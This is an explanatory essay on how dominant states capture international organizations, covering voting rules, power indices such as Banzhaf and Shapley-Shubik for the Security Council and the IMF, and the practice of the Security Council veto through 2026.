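# How powerful states capture international organizations: vetoes, weighted votes and the case of a shared AI advisor

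## What capture means and how international organizations make decisions

States create international organizations by treaty to do things they cannot easily do alone. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, the World Bank finances development projects, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the United Nations Security Council makes binding decisions on war and peace. Each has a mandate to serve its whole membership but depends much more on a handful of members than on the rest. Political scientists have long asked to what extent those few members get decisions that the rules alone would not give them. The question now extends to artificial intelligence, because some researchers are studying whether governments should jointly build and run an advanced system. Forethought's *An overview of some international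 organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is part of a series on that idea. The member that supplied most of the computers and engineers could try to use a shared system for its own ends, regardless of its share of the votes.

In 1992, Zimbabwe held one of the ten temporary seats on the UN Security Council, which go to elected states for two-year terms. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) cites an account by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland in which Zimbabwe faced a threat of new conditions on its IMF loans for voting against a US-sponsored resolution on Iraq, and reversed its position. The United States got the vote it wanted, apparently by using the IMF, which had no mandate over Iraq.

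That does not yet show that the United States captured the IMF. We would also need to know whether the Fund was prepared to impose the conditions, and whether it would have asked the same of a borrower with similar finances but no seat on the Council. The second point is hard to check because, if a threat works, the Fund never has to decide whether to impose the conditions, and the loan file may look ordinary.

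### Capture, privilege and persuasion

Capture occurs when a dominant state gets an organization to make a decision that benefits that state but goes against the organization's mandate or standards. A dominant state is a member whose money, force or technology the organization cannot easily do without.

The term "capture" comes from the study of domestic regulators, such as the agencies that oversee banks or railroads. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that an industry repeatedly steers away from the public interest and towards its own. Their full definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that this happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Intent matters for states too, since a dominant state often benefits from decisions that it did nothing to bring about. The requirement of repetition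 fits international organizations less well. Domestic regulators issue rulings all the time, but findings that a country has broken its nuclear commitments are rare, and one biased decision of that sort could matter more than many biased loans.

Engstrom (2013) points out a gap in any such definition. To claim that policy left the public interest, one must first say what the public interest was, and the claim then depends on a difficult counterfactual. Carpenter, in ProMarket, responds by defining the public interest through the statutes that Congress has passed. For an international organization, the founding treaty can play that role. But treaties tend to state purposes broadly, so the organization's own working standards (what makes a project worth a loan, how much evidence an inspector needs) usually give a firmer benchmark. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree. A loan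 on slightly softer terms than usual would be near the weak end, and a loan with no economic case would be near the strong end.

Most writing on capture is about private captors. International IDEA's *State Capture* (2025) describes individuals or groups who bend state institutions to private ends, and Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation*, look at powerful firms and special interests that hijack global rules. When the captor is a member government, capture is harder to distinguish from legitimate influence. A railroad has no lawful vote in the commission that regulates it, but the United States has about 16 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm, and nobody disputes its right to cast them.

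Capture should be distinguished from the use of privileges that the members agreed to. When one of the five permanent members of the Security Council vetoes a resolution, it uses a right that every state accepted on joining the United Nations. This is constitutional even though the veto may be a bad rule and may even defeat the Council's purpose in a given war, and the remedy is to amend the treaty. Ordinary persuasion is not capture either. Large states are often persuasive because they have large ministries that supply their delegates with better data than anyone else has. A rough test for persuasion is whether the same argument would have succeeded if a small state such as Denmark had made it.

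Political scientists also distinguish formal control, which comes from written rules, from informal control, which works through pressure, favours, staff or the agenda. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, argues that the two coexist. States with good alternatives to working through an organization cannot credibly promise to obey rules that hurt them when they care intensely about the outcome, so organizations develop informal procedures that accommodate them. PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions* reports Stone's observation that the United States had 17 percent of the vote in the IMF and yet "runs the show".

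A dominant state can capture an organization through its formal powers, so formal control is not always legitimate. For example, the state can use votes it lawfully holds to push through a loan that fails the lender's own criteria. Informal influence, such as lobbying a director over lunch, is not capture if it changes nothing of substance. Stone's theory raises a more awkward question. If the other members know about the informal access and stay anyway, have they agreed to it, much as they agreed to the veto? Malis and colleagues write that ordinary members join fully aware of the manipulation. But tolerating a practice is weaker than consenting to it in a treaty. No text defines how far the informal access goes, and Stone himself holds that powerful states undermine an organization's legitimacy when they abuse it, which would make little sense if the other members had agreed to whatever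 the powerful states chose to do.

Some hard bargaining does not meet the definition of capture. In the negotiations that produced the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, several members of the older trade agreement, the GATT, resisted new commitments. The major trading powers responded with a plan to leave the GATT and sign a new treaty, which other members would also have to sign to keep trade benefits with them. Some members called this coercive, according to Forethought, and they had little choice but to give in. The major powers were using their outside option, but this was not capture because the GATT itself made no decision against its mandate.

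### Assemblies, boards and secretariats

Large organizations usually have an assembly of all members, a smaller executive board that takes most of the decisions, and a secretariat, which is the permanent staff and its head. The same name can refer to different bodies in different organizations. The "Board of Governors" is the assembly of all members at the IMF and the World Bank, but at the IAEA it is the smaller board, with 35 seats, and the full membership meets as the General Conference.

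At the World Bank, 189 member states share 25 executive directors. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom each have their own director, while India's director also represents Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. Bank staff prepare each project with the borrowing government, appraise its value and risks, and decide whether to recommend it to the directors, who can approve only the projects that reach them.

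Malis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this arrangement with three players: a hegemon (their word for the dominant state), the other members and the secretariat. Each project has some developmental value and some political value. In the main version, the hegemon cares only about the political value, and the secretariat cares about neither. The secretariat wants projects approved because approvals bring it budget and work. It estimates a project's developmental value, with more accuracy the more expertise it has, and then chooses whether to recommend the project.

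Even so, the secretariat behaves as if it shared the hegemon's aims. It proposes weak projects that it would have dropped without the hegemon's support. It also proposes projects of no political interest, provided they are good enough to win over everyone else. As expertise rises, the other members follow the staff's advice more often and the hegemon gains less from its votes, until eventually it would rather leave. Treating the secretariat as single-minded is a deliberate simplification. But the mechanism does not depend on anyone giving an order, and the hegemon exerts much of its influence before any vote.

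### The voting rules

Five rules, alone or in combination, cover most of what organizations do. The examples come from Forethought.

| Rule | What a decision needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The agreement of every member | NATO; the OECD, a body of 38 developed countries |
| One state, one vote | More than half the votes, one per member | UN General Assembly; World Health Organization |
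| Weighted voting | Enough votes, which members hold in unequal numbers, usually by money paid in or use made | IMF; World Bank; the ITER fusion project |
| Supermajority | A set share above one half | Two thirds for the World Health Organization's budget; 85 percent for IMF treaty amendments |
| Veto | No objection from a member that holds the right to block alone | The five permanent members of the Security Council |

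Among 266 organizations from the decades after the Second World War, about 45 percent began with majority voting, 35 percent with unanimity and 20 percent with weighted votes.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, explain the choice of voting rule by two costs. Decision costs are the time and side payments needed to reach agreement. Exploitation costs are what the outvoted lose when others decide against them. If six of ten states would gain 3 each from a project and the other four would lose 5 each, the group would lose 2 overall, yet a simple majority would pass it. If nine states would gain 5 each and the tenth would lose 1, the group would gain 44, but under unanimity the tenth state could block the project or hold out for a payment far above its loss. A two-thirds rule would block the first project and pass the second, which is better for the group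 both times, but only because of the numbers chosen here. A higher threshold always makes exploitation harder and agreement slower.

Unanimity also helps when decisions can't be enforced. No police force enforces most international decisions, so an outvoted state can ignore the result. Maggi and Morelli show in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that when a voting system has to enforce itself, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. But in a survey of roughly 1,000 delegates to about 50 organizations, summarized by Forethought, delegates reported less problem-solving where consensus was the rule.

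Organizations that decide by majority with equal votes have trouble keeping powerful states as members, at least when decisions are binding. The planned International Trade Organization of the 1940s never began work because its voting rules did not favour the Western powers. The General Assembly survived with equal votes, but the powerful states expected to lose there and made sure that its resolutions would not bind them. Weighted voting solves this problem by giving powerful states more votes. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) finds that rich states have repeatedly asked for this on the ground that they contribute more money. Weaker states then bear the risk of being outvoted, and they seem to protect themselves by securing a right to leave. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, 41 percent of organizations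 with unanimity have an exit clause, compared with 57 percent of those with equal-vote majorities and 77 percent of those with weighted votes.

Supermajorities and vetoes add blocking power, the ability to stop what others want, but no power to get things done. The Security Council has both because, at its founding, the great powers insisted on a veto and the small states insisted on a high threshold (now nine votes of fifteen). Forethought describes the result as gridlock by default. Researchers use power indices to calculate how much influence a given share of votes confers under a given threshold, and *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) notes that real voting power can differ from voting weight.

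Posner and Sykes find all these systems unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of designing a voting system more than the great powers. They argue that quadratic voting would, in theory, work better. Members would buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote would cost 1 and ten would cost 100, and states would spend heavily only on what matters most to them. Posner and Sykes may be right about the formal rules, but better rules help less if decisions also depend on other things.

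International organizations often make decisions without a vote. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in decision by consensus. Vote shares can still count under consensus, even though any member, including a small state, can object. At the IMF, the chair normally judges the "sense of the meeting", a position whose supporters hold enough votes to win if a vote took place. The World Bank's directors work in much the same way. Decisions made like this leave no roll call to show who lost. Steinberg is more critical of consensus in world trade talks. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) argues that the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda, and calls consensus among formal equals "organized hypocrisy".

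### The problem of evidence

A decision that pleases a dominant state may also be the right one. The United States might favour a loan to an ally because the ally is in trouble and has a sensible plan, and the IMF might grant it for the same reasons.

Writers on domestic capture have often overlooked this difficulty. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would eventually adopt the railroads' view. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one interested observer expected. They also object to inferring capture from who benefits. When large textile firms stopped opposing a rule on cotton dust, an economist concluded that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors, but inertia or broad public support would explain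 the rule's survival just as well. In his chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter calls the evidentiary standards of this literature "rather low". The story about Zimbabwe, taken alone, is the same kind of evidence as Olney's letter.

Better studies use a comparison case as a stand-in for the counterfactual Engstrom asks for. If two countries have similar debts and reserves, and the one that matters to the United States gets easier terms, need alone does not explain the gap. These comparisons are imperfect because US allies differ from other countries in many ways, some of which are good reasons to lend.

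The timing of lending helps rule out some other explanations. A country's institutions and trade links change slowly, so they cannot easily explain a jump in lending that begins when the country joins the Security Council and ends when it leaves. This is why temporary seats attract so much research. Malis and colleagues cite studies that find larger IMF loans and World Bank commitments for developing countries during their terms, along with other signs of American influence. They also note that Copelovitch and Powers (2021) have challenged the conventional wisdom on powerful states' influence.

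The evidence closest to the definition of capture is a departure from the organization's own standards, such as a project that the board approves despite a poor appraisal or a loan with fewer conditions than the lender normally requires. Such departures are not always signs of capture, since organizations sometimes bend their standards in an emergency for reasons unrelated to a dominant state. Capture can also occur without a visible departure. If staff slant their recommendations in advance, as in the model by Malis and colleagues, the appraisal will already favour the project, and a researcher who compares it with the decision will find nothing wrong.

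## How votes, thresholds and vetoes turn into power

A state's share of the votes is a poor guide to the power the rules give it, and we need to know that power before we can judge whether a dominant state gets more than the rules give it. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The largest member can pass a decision with either of the others, but the two smaller members have only 50 votes between them and cannot pass one without it. The member with 1 vote therefore has as much voting power as the member with 49.

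If the threshold rises from 51 to 52 and each member keeps the same number of votes, the members with 50 votes and 1 vote can no longer pass a decision together. The smallest member can then never affect the result, and the member with 49 votes has as much power as the member with 50.

Luxembourg was once in the position of that smallest member. From 1958 to 1973, France, Germany and Italy each had 4 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025, *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*). Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other member had an even number.

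### Two ways to count power

A winning coalition is a group of members with enough votes to pass a decision. A member's vote is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The two best-known power indices both count decisive votes, but in different ways.

The Banzhaf index takes every winning coalition in turn and notes whose votes are decisive:

Banzhaf index of member i = ηᵢ ÷ (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

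Here n is the number of members and ηᵢ is the number of coalitions in which member i is decisive. With 50, 49 and 1 votes and a threshold of 51, three coalitions win: 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three together. The largest member is decisive in all three, and each of the others in one. That makes five decisive votes, so the index is 60 percent for the largest member and 20 percent for each of the others. Dividing ηᵢ instead by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other members can vote, gives an absolute version of the index, which is the chance that member i decides the outcome if all the others vote by coin toss.

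Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the other index in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Imagine that the members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The one whose arrival turns it into a winning coalition is the pivotal member, and the index is the share of all possible orders in which a given member is pivotal:

Shapley-Shubik index of member i = the sum of s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

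The sum runs over every losing coalition that member i would turn into a winning one, and s is the size of that coalition before i joins. The term s! counts the orders in which its members can arrive before i, and (n − s − 1)! counts the orders in which the remaining members can arrive after i. Three members can arrive in six orders. The largest member is pivotal in four and each of the others in one, so their shares of power are 67, 17 and 17 percent.

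### The Security Council

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no permanent member against it. The standard calculation simplifies this by requiring all five permanent members to vote yes, along with at least four of the ten temporary members. The temporary members can vote yes or no in 1,024 combinations, and at least four vote yes in 848 of them. The whole Council has 32,768 possible combinations, so about 2.6 percent pass a resolution. The figure was 2.8 percent before 1965, when the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman found the original Council "nearly immobilized" and the enlarged one slightly worse.

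A permanent member is decisive in all 848 winning coalitions. A temporary member is decisive only when exactly three of the other nine temporary members are in favour, which can happen in 84 ways. The fifteen members together have 5,080 decisive votes, so the Banzhaf index is about 16.7 percent for each permanent member and 1.7 percent for each temporary one. The Shapley-Shubik index is about 19.6 percent for each permanent member and 0.19 percent for each temporary one.

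That is a ratio of ten to one on the first index and roughly a hundred to one on the second. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) adds the Deegan-Packel index, which counts only coalitions that would fail if any member left. On that index the ratio is 2.5 to one. Abe points out that critics of the Council have an incentive to quote the largest ratio and its defenders the smallest.

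The first two indices differ so much because they treat near-unanimous votes differently. The Banzhaf count gives every coalition the same weight, while the Shapley-Shubik count gives every coalition size the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size. A temporary member is decisive only when exactly eight of the other fourteen members are in favour. There are 3,003 ways to pick eight members out of fourteen, so each of those cases has very little weight in the Shapley-Shubik count. All fourteen others can agree in only one way, so that single case has a fifteenth of the total weight, and a permanent member is decisive there because it can still veto. About three quarters of a permanent member's Shapley-Shubik index comes from cases where at most two of the other fourteen members withhold support, which are only 56 of the 848 cases where the Banzhaf count finds it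 decisive.

Which index to use depends on what the members are deciding. Kovács and colleagues follow the voting-power specialists Felsenthal and Machover, who distinguish a member's influence over whether a proposal passes from the share of a fixed prize that the member can expect. The Banzhaf index measures influence, and the Shapley-Shubik index measures the expected share. Supporters of a sanctions resolution don't divide a prize, so the Banzhaf index seems to fit most of the Council's work better.

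### Blocking and initiating

Neither index separates the power to stop a decision from the power to get one passed. Coleman proposed measures that do. Let ω be the number of winning coalitions:

Power of the organization to act = ω ÷ 2ⁿ

Power of member i to prevent action = ηᵢ ÷ ω

Power of member i to initiate action = ηᵢ ÷ (2ⁿ − ω)

A member's preventing power is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if it left. Its initiating power is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. The two are equal under a simple majority, but on the Security Council a permanent member has a preventing power of 100 percent and an initiating power of 2.7 percent. For a temporary member, the figures are 9.9 and 0.3 percent.

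A veto is equivalent to a threshold too high to reach without the vetoing member's votes. *Squaring the Circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) rewrites the Security Council's rule as a weighted vote in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each temporary member has 1, and a resolution needs 39 of the 45. If one permanent member votes against a resolution, the other 14 members can reach only 38. Each permanent member therefore has 15.6 percent of the votes, and the threshold is 86.7 percent. The IMF requires 85 percent for its most important decisions, and the United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes there, so it can block those decisions alone, much as a permanent member can block a Council resolution.

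When a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, a member with just over 15 percent can block it, because all the others together have just under 85 percent. But to pass a decision, that member needs almost 70 percentage points from the others. With its present share, the United States needs 82 percent of all the votes that other members hold, compared with about 40 percent under a simple majority.

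In 1943, the American plan for what became the IMF called for a four-fifths majority on major issues. John Maynard Keynes, Britain's lead negotiator, told the House of Lords that this rule might let gold-producing countries stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. The United States could therefore lose more sovereignty under its own plan than under the British one. The economist Dennis Leech tested that argument sixty years later.

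### The indices at the IMF

Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, used the votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.55 percent in the Board of Governors. At a 50 percent threshold its Banzhaf index was 25.4 percent. At 85 percent it was 3.6 percent, practically the same as Japan's, although Japan had only 6.3 percent of the votes. Leech also calculated Coleman's measures at different thresholds:

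| Threshold | Coalitions that win | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent | Japan's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% | 12% |
| 70% | 3% | 99.99% | 3% | 79% | 3% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.001% |

The pattern still holds after later changes in vote shares. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* finds that the United States, with 16.5 percent of current votes, has 23.3 percent of the power at a 50 percent threshold and 2.9 percent at an 85 percent threshold. Its power would match its votes most closely at a threshold of about 58 percent, but then only 26 percent of coalitions would win.

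Under a simple majority, the United States has a larger share of the power than of the votes. If the nearly 180 other members each vote by coin toss, their yes votes usually come to about half of their total, so the side the United States joins usually wins. The effect grows with the number of small members. In an example from the same paper, one member has 20 percent of the votes and 300 equal members share the rest. The large member's Banzhaf index is 99.9 percent. Its Shapley-Shubik index is only about 25 percent, because it is pivotal only if it joins when the small members already in the coalition hold between 30 and 50 percent of all votes.

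The Shapley-Shubik index gives strong states more power than the Banzhaf index does on the Security Council, but here the Banzhaf index gives them more. Leech prefers Banzhaf, partly because it agreed better with independent evidence in a study of company shareholders. But the 99.9 percent figure assumes that 300 members vote independently. If small states voted in regional groups, their votes would cancel out less.

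Leech concludes that Keynes was right and that the United States would gain influence by giving up the 85 percent rule. Under that rule, it would need almost 70 percent of the votes to have 17.55 percent of the power. Giving up the rule makes sense for a state that wants to change things as often as it wants to stop them, but a state content with the existing rules loses little when nothing passes. The 85 percent rule also covers only certain matters. The IMF decides its ordinary business by simple majority, so the United States has both a large say over everyday decisions and a veto over changes to the system. This is a better position than either column of Leech's table shows on its own.

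Japan's figures in the last row of the table also show that the indices are misleading at high thresholds. They give Japan almost the same power to prevent action as the United States, although Japan has no veto. This happens because coalitions formed by coin tosses almost never reach 85 percent, and those that do nearly always only just reach it. By Leech's figures, about half a percent of the coalitions that reach 85 percent would also reach 90 percent, so nearly all the rest would fail if they lost a member of Japan's size. Real proposals often have much broader support. If every other member supports a proposal, the United States can still block it, but Japan cannot.

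These results are for the full membership. On the smaller Executive Board, most directors cast the votes of a group of countries as a block, which can add to the power of the country that dominates the group. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* (Leech and Leech, 2012) finds that this gives disproportionate power to some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands, and effectively disenfranchises many others.

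### What the indices leave out

The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin to decide its vote. Hosli and colleagues concede that this assumption is "implausibly strong" as a description of voting, but defend it as a way to assess a voting rule independently of the members who use it. They also tested how much the assumption matters on the Security Council by replacing the permanent members' random votes with votes correlated as they were in the General Assembly from 1946 to 2002. The results hardly changed. The United States, Britain and France tended to vote together and against Russia and China, and the effects of these two tendencies largely offset each other.

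That check still assumed that each member was equally likely to vote yes or no. In practice, votes against a draft are rare on the Council, because members bargain beforehand and usually drop a draft that is going to fail. The 2.6 percent figure therefore can't be used to forecast how many resolutions will pass. Rivalries between states can also change the members' Banzhaf indices. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) calculates the effect of two temporary members refusing ever to vote together. Their indices fall from 1.65 to about 1.5 percent, and those of the other eight temporary members rise to about 2.1 percent.

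The standard calculation also counts a permanent member's abstention as a veto, so its 848 winning coalitions leave out every resolution that passes with a permanent member abstaining. The Council stopped treating abstentions as vetoes after an early Soviet precedent, and permanent members now often abstain to let a resolution through without supporting it. If one of them abstains, the resolution needs votes from five temporary members instead of four. If all five abstained, nine temporary members could pass it alone.

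The formulas leave out money, pressure and control of the agenda. In 1992 Zimbabwe and Japan both held temporary seats on the Security Council, and either index gives them exactly the same power. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis dismissed power indices on similar grounds, arguing that a method that ignores what members want cannot explain what they do. Leech replies that the indices are tools for designing institutions and were never meant to model behaviour, and that voting strength shapes the bargaining even when the IMF decides by consensus. His reply is plausible, but it means that an index can only be a baseline for studying capture.

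## The Security Council veto in practice

Power indices are based on votes, so they don't measure how the Security Council veto affects negotiations over a text before the vote. They also don't measure what happens after a mandate expires because the Council could not agree to renew it.

Article 27 of the UN Charter establishes the veto without using the word. Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, need the votes of any nine members. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The article also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on it.

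### From draft to vote

Any member may propose a resolution. On most recurring subjects, one state, which diplomats call the penholder, writes the first draft. The penholder is usually the United States, Britain or France, and it often shows the draft to other permanent members before the elected members see it. After negotiations, the penholder decides whether to ask for a vote.

If a permanent member signals that it will vote no, the sponsor of a draft resolution can weaken it, drop it or put it to a vote anyway. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of the system that brought UN aid into Syria without the government's consent, although 13 members voted for it. Four days later the Council renewed the system for six months, the period Russia wanted.

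The threat of a veto is sometimes enough to prevent a vote. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto". *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent research organization Security Council Report, notes that NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorization because of concerns that Russia and possibly China would veto a resolution. No official list records these threats, so any count of vetoes understates how much the permanent members block.

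A sponsor may also call a vote it expects to lose. Russia has complained in the General Assembly that vetoes often come from "the desire to portray the opponent in a negative light". Russia has an obvious interest in this view, but it is probably right about some votes, since a sponsor may prefer a rival's public veto to a text stripped of its substance.

A permanent member's no vote counts as a veto only if the draft has the nine votes it needs to pass, as the British government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains. A draft with fewer than nine fails anyway. A permanent member can let a draft pass by abstaining. The United States vetoed three drafts on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and February 2024, but it abstained in March 2024, and the Council's first demand for a ceasefire there passed with 14 votes.

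### The duty to abstain

Under Article 27(3), a Council member that is a party to a dispute must not vote on decisions about settling it peacefully. Members took this rule seriously at first. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. One scholar counted 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Argentina abstained in 1960, when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory, but few members have done so since.

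Permanent members have vetoed drafts about their own use of force. Britain and France did so over Suez in 1956, the United States over its invasion of Panama in 1989, and Russia over Crimea in 2014. The duty of parties to a dispute to abstain did not clearly apply in every case. It covers decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, but not those under Chapter VII, on coercive measures, and many drafts do not specify a chapter.

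The larger obstacle is that the Charter does not say who decides whether a state is a party to a dispute. Nine members could try to settle the question as a procedural matter, but the state concerned would probably insist that the question was substantive and veto it too. Diplomats call this manoeuvre the "double veto". The other permanent members have little reason to press the point, because they may want to vote on their own disputes later.

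### Who has used it

The UN's list of vetoes, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, gives the date, subject and vetoing state for each. The first three columns below count the vetoes on that list, which omits some vetoed amendments, including two that Russia vetoed in 2025. The last column comes from a fuller tally, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026).

| State | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 | 2010 to September 2025 | All since 1946, to April 2026 |
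|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 10 | 6 | 33 | 156 |
| United States | 67 | 15 | 11 | 94 |
| Britain | 27 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 1 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| France | 14 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Two further vetoed drafts, in September and October 2026, bring Russia to 158 and China to 23.

The number of vetoes a state casts depends heavily on how often it is in the minority. The Soviet Union cast about a hundred vetoes before 1970, while the United States cast none, because most UN members then leaned towards the West and it seldom needed one. After decolonization changed the membership, the United States became the most frequent user of the veto, most often to protect Israel. Veto totals also combine very different decisions. Of the 156 Soviet and Russian vetoes, 51 blocked applications for UN membership, many of them from the 1950s.

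Russia and China now account for most vetoes. China rarely vetoes alone, and all 16 of its vetoes since 2007 in the library's list were cast jointly with Russia. Britain and France last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they helped the United States block condemnation of the US invasion of Panama. Vetoes have become more frequent overall, with Security Council Report counting 37 vetoed drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years.

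### When a mandate runs out

A veto leads to whatever would happen if the Council made no decision. Vetoing a new measure leaves things as they are. But the Council sets up most peacekeeping missions and expert panels for fixed periods, so vetoing their renewal ends them.

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US draft to renew the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it, two voted against it, and two abstained, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The panel's mandate was due to expire nine days later.

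The legal dispute behind that vote involved an unusual clause that bypassed the veto. When the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal, it provided that they would return automatically after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, and in the Western view the sanctions came back that September. Russia held that the Council's consideration of the Iran issue had ended in October 2025. It objected to holding the 2026 meeting, but it could not veto the agenda.

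The veto removed the experts who reported on breaches, but the sanctions remain because they have no expiry date. The United States complained that Russia and China had acted to suppress "reporting that implicates their own activities", and said it would concentrate on appointing a chair for the sanctions committee and updating its list of targets. Russia and China can't repeal the sanctions, since the three Western permanent members can veto that. Each side can therefore stop the other from changing the default, which favours Russia and China on monitoring and the West on the sanctions.

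Six weeks later a veto ended an entire mission. The UN had kept a force in Western Sahara since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco, which controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front, which wants independence. The mission was also supposed to organize a referendum that never took place. Its mandate ran to 31 October 2026, and the Council voted on two drafts the day before. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, describes both:

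| Draft | What it would have done | For | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended the mission in April 2027, created a political mission with no referendum to prepare, and endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty | 11 | Russia vetoed it |
| Russia | Extended the existing mandate to October 2027 | 3 | Too few votes, with 1 against and 11 abstentions |

The United States voted against the Russian draft, but this was not a veto because the draft was six votes short of passing. If six of the abstaining members had supported it, the American vote would have been a veto.

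Both drafts would have extended the mission by at least six months, but it closed on 1 November. It had an authorized strength of 534 people and an annual budget of more than $62 million, according to ABC News' *UN’s peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). The votes suggest that Russia preferred closing the mission to accepting the American plan, and that the United States preferred closing it to continuing it as it was for another year. If so, the mission could close without that being either country's first choice.

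Morocco was content to let Minurso's mandate expire after Russia's veto. *Morocco Closes Minurso Chapter After Russian Veto* (Al Mouahidi, 2026) reports the foreign minister's statement that Rabat knew of the veto days in advance and chose not to renegotiate. An expiry date gives a strong bargaining position to any state that can accept expiry, including one that has no veto but is on good terms with a state that does.

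Permanent members have also used votes on renewing missions to pursue aims that had little to do with the mission. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension of the UN force in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan, although Beijing gave a different reason. On 30 June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted peacekeepers exempted from the new International Criminal Court. Twelve days later the Council granted a one-year exemption to personnel from states outside the court and renewed the mission.

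In 2002 the United States used its power to block Council decisions to bring about one it wanted, which a permanent member has little power to do under the formal rules. A veto alone is not capture, but the exemption is a more difficult case because the Council made a decision that benefited one member and that most members would not have made freely.

### Choosing the Secretary-General

The General Assembly can appoint a Secretary-General only on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other fourteen members supported. The usual totals leave out most vetoes of this kind because permanent members cast them in private. Global Policy Forum's *Changing Patterns in the Use of the Veto in the Security Council*, an older count, puts them at 43.

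The Council first holds informal straw polls on the candidates for Secretary-General. Members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion", and the permanent members use red ballots so that everyone can see whether a "discourage" vote amounts to a threatened veto. The ballots are secret, so a permanent member can block a candidate without explaining why or even admitting it.

António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and after ten straw polls the Council has not agreed on a successor. These were the results for the leading candidates on 30 November, from ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026):

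| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Of these, permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has more than the nine votes she needs, but two permanent members oppose her. Nusseibeh is one vote short, and one permanent member opposes her, down from three members ten days earlier. Some diplomats speculate that an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker in January while the search continues, probably with new candidates.

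The General Assembly has got round such a deadlock once. In 1950, after the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, the Assembly extended his term by three years without the Council's recommendation. The Soviet Union then refused to deal with him, which made it hard for him to do the job, and he announced his resignation in 1952.

The veto over this appointment affects who can become a viable candidate, though a permanent member can't use it to impose one. Anyone who wants the job, or a second term, has reason to avoid offending any of the five permanent members years before the vote.

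### The bargain of 1945

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the veto at Yalta in February 1945 and defended it that spring at the San Francisco conference, where delegates wrote the UN Charter. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the council could block a decision, and the United States had never joined. Restricting the veto to five states would make deadlock less likely while giving the strongest powers a reason to belong.

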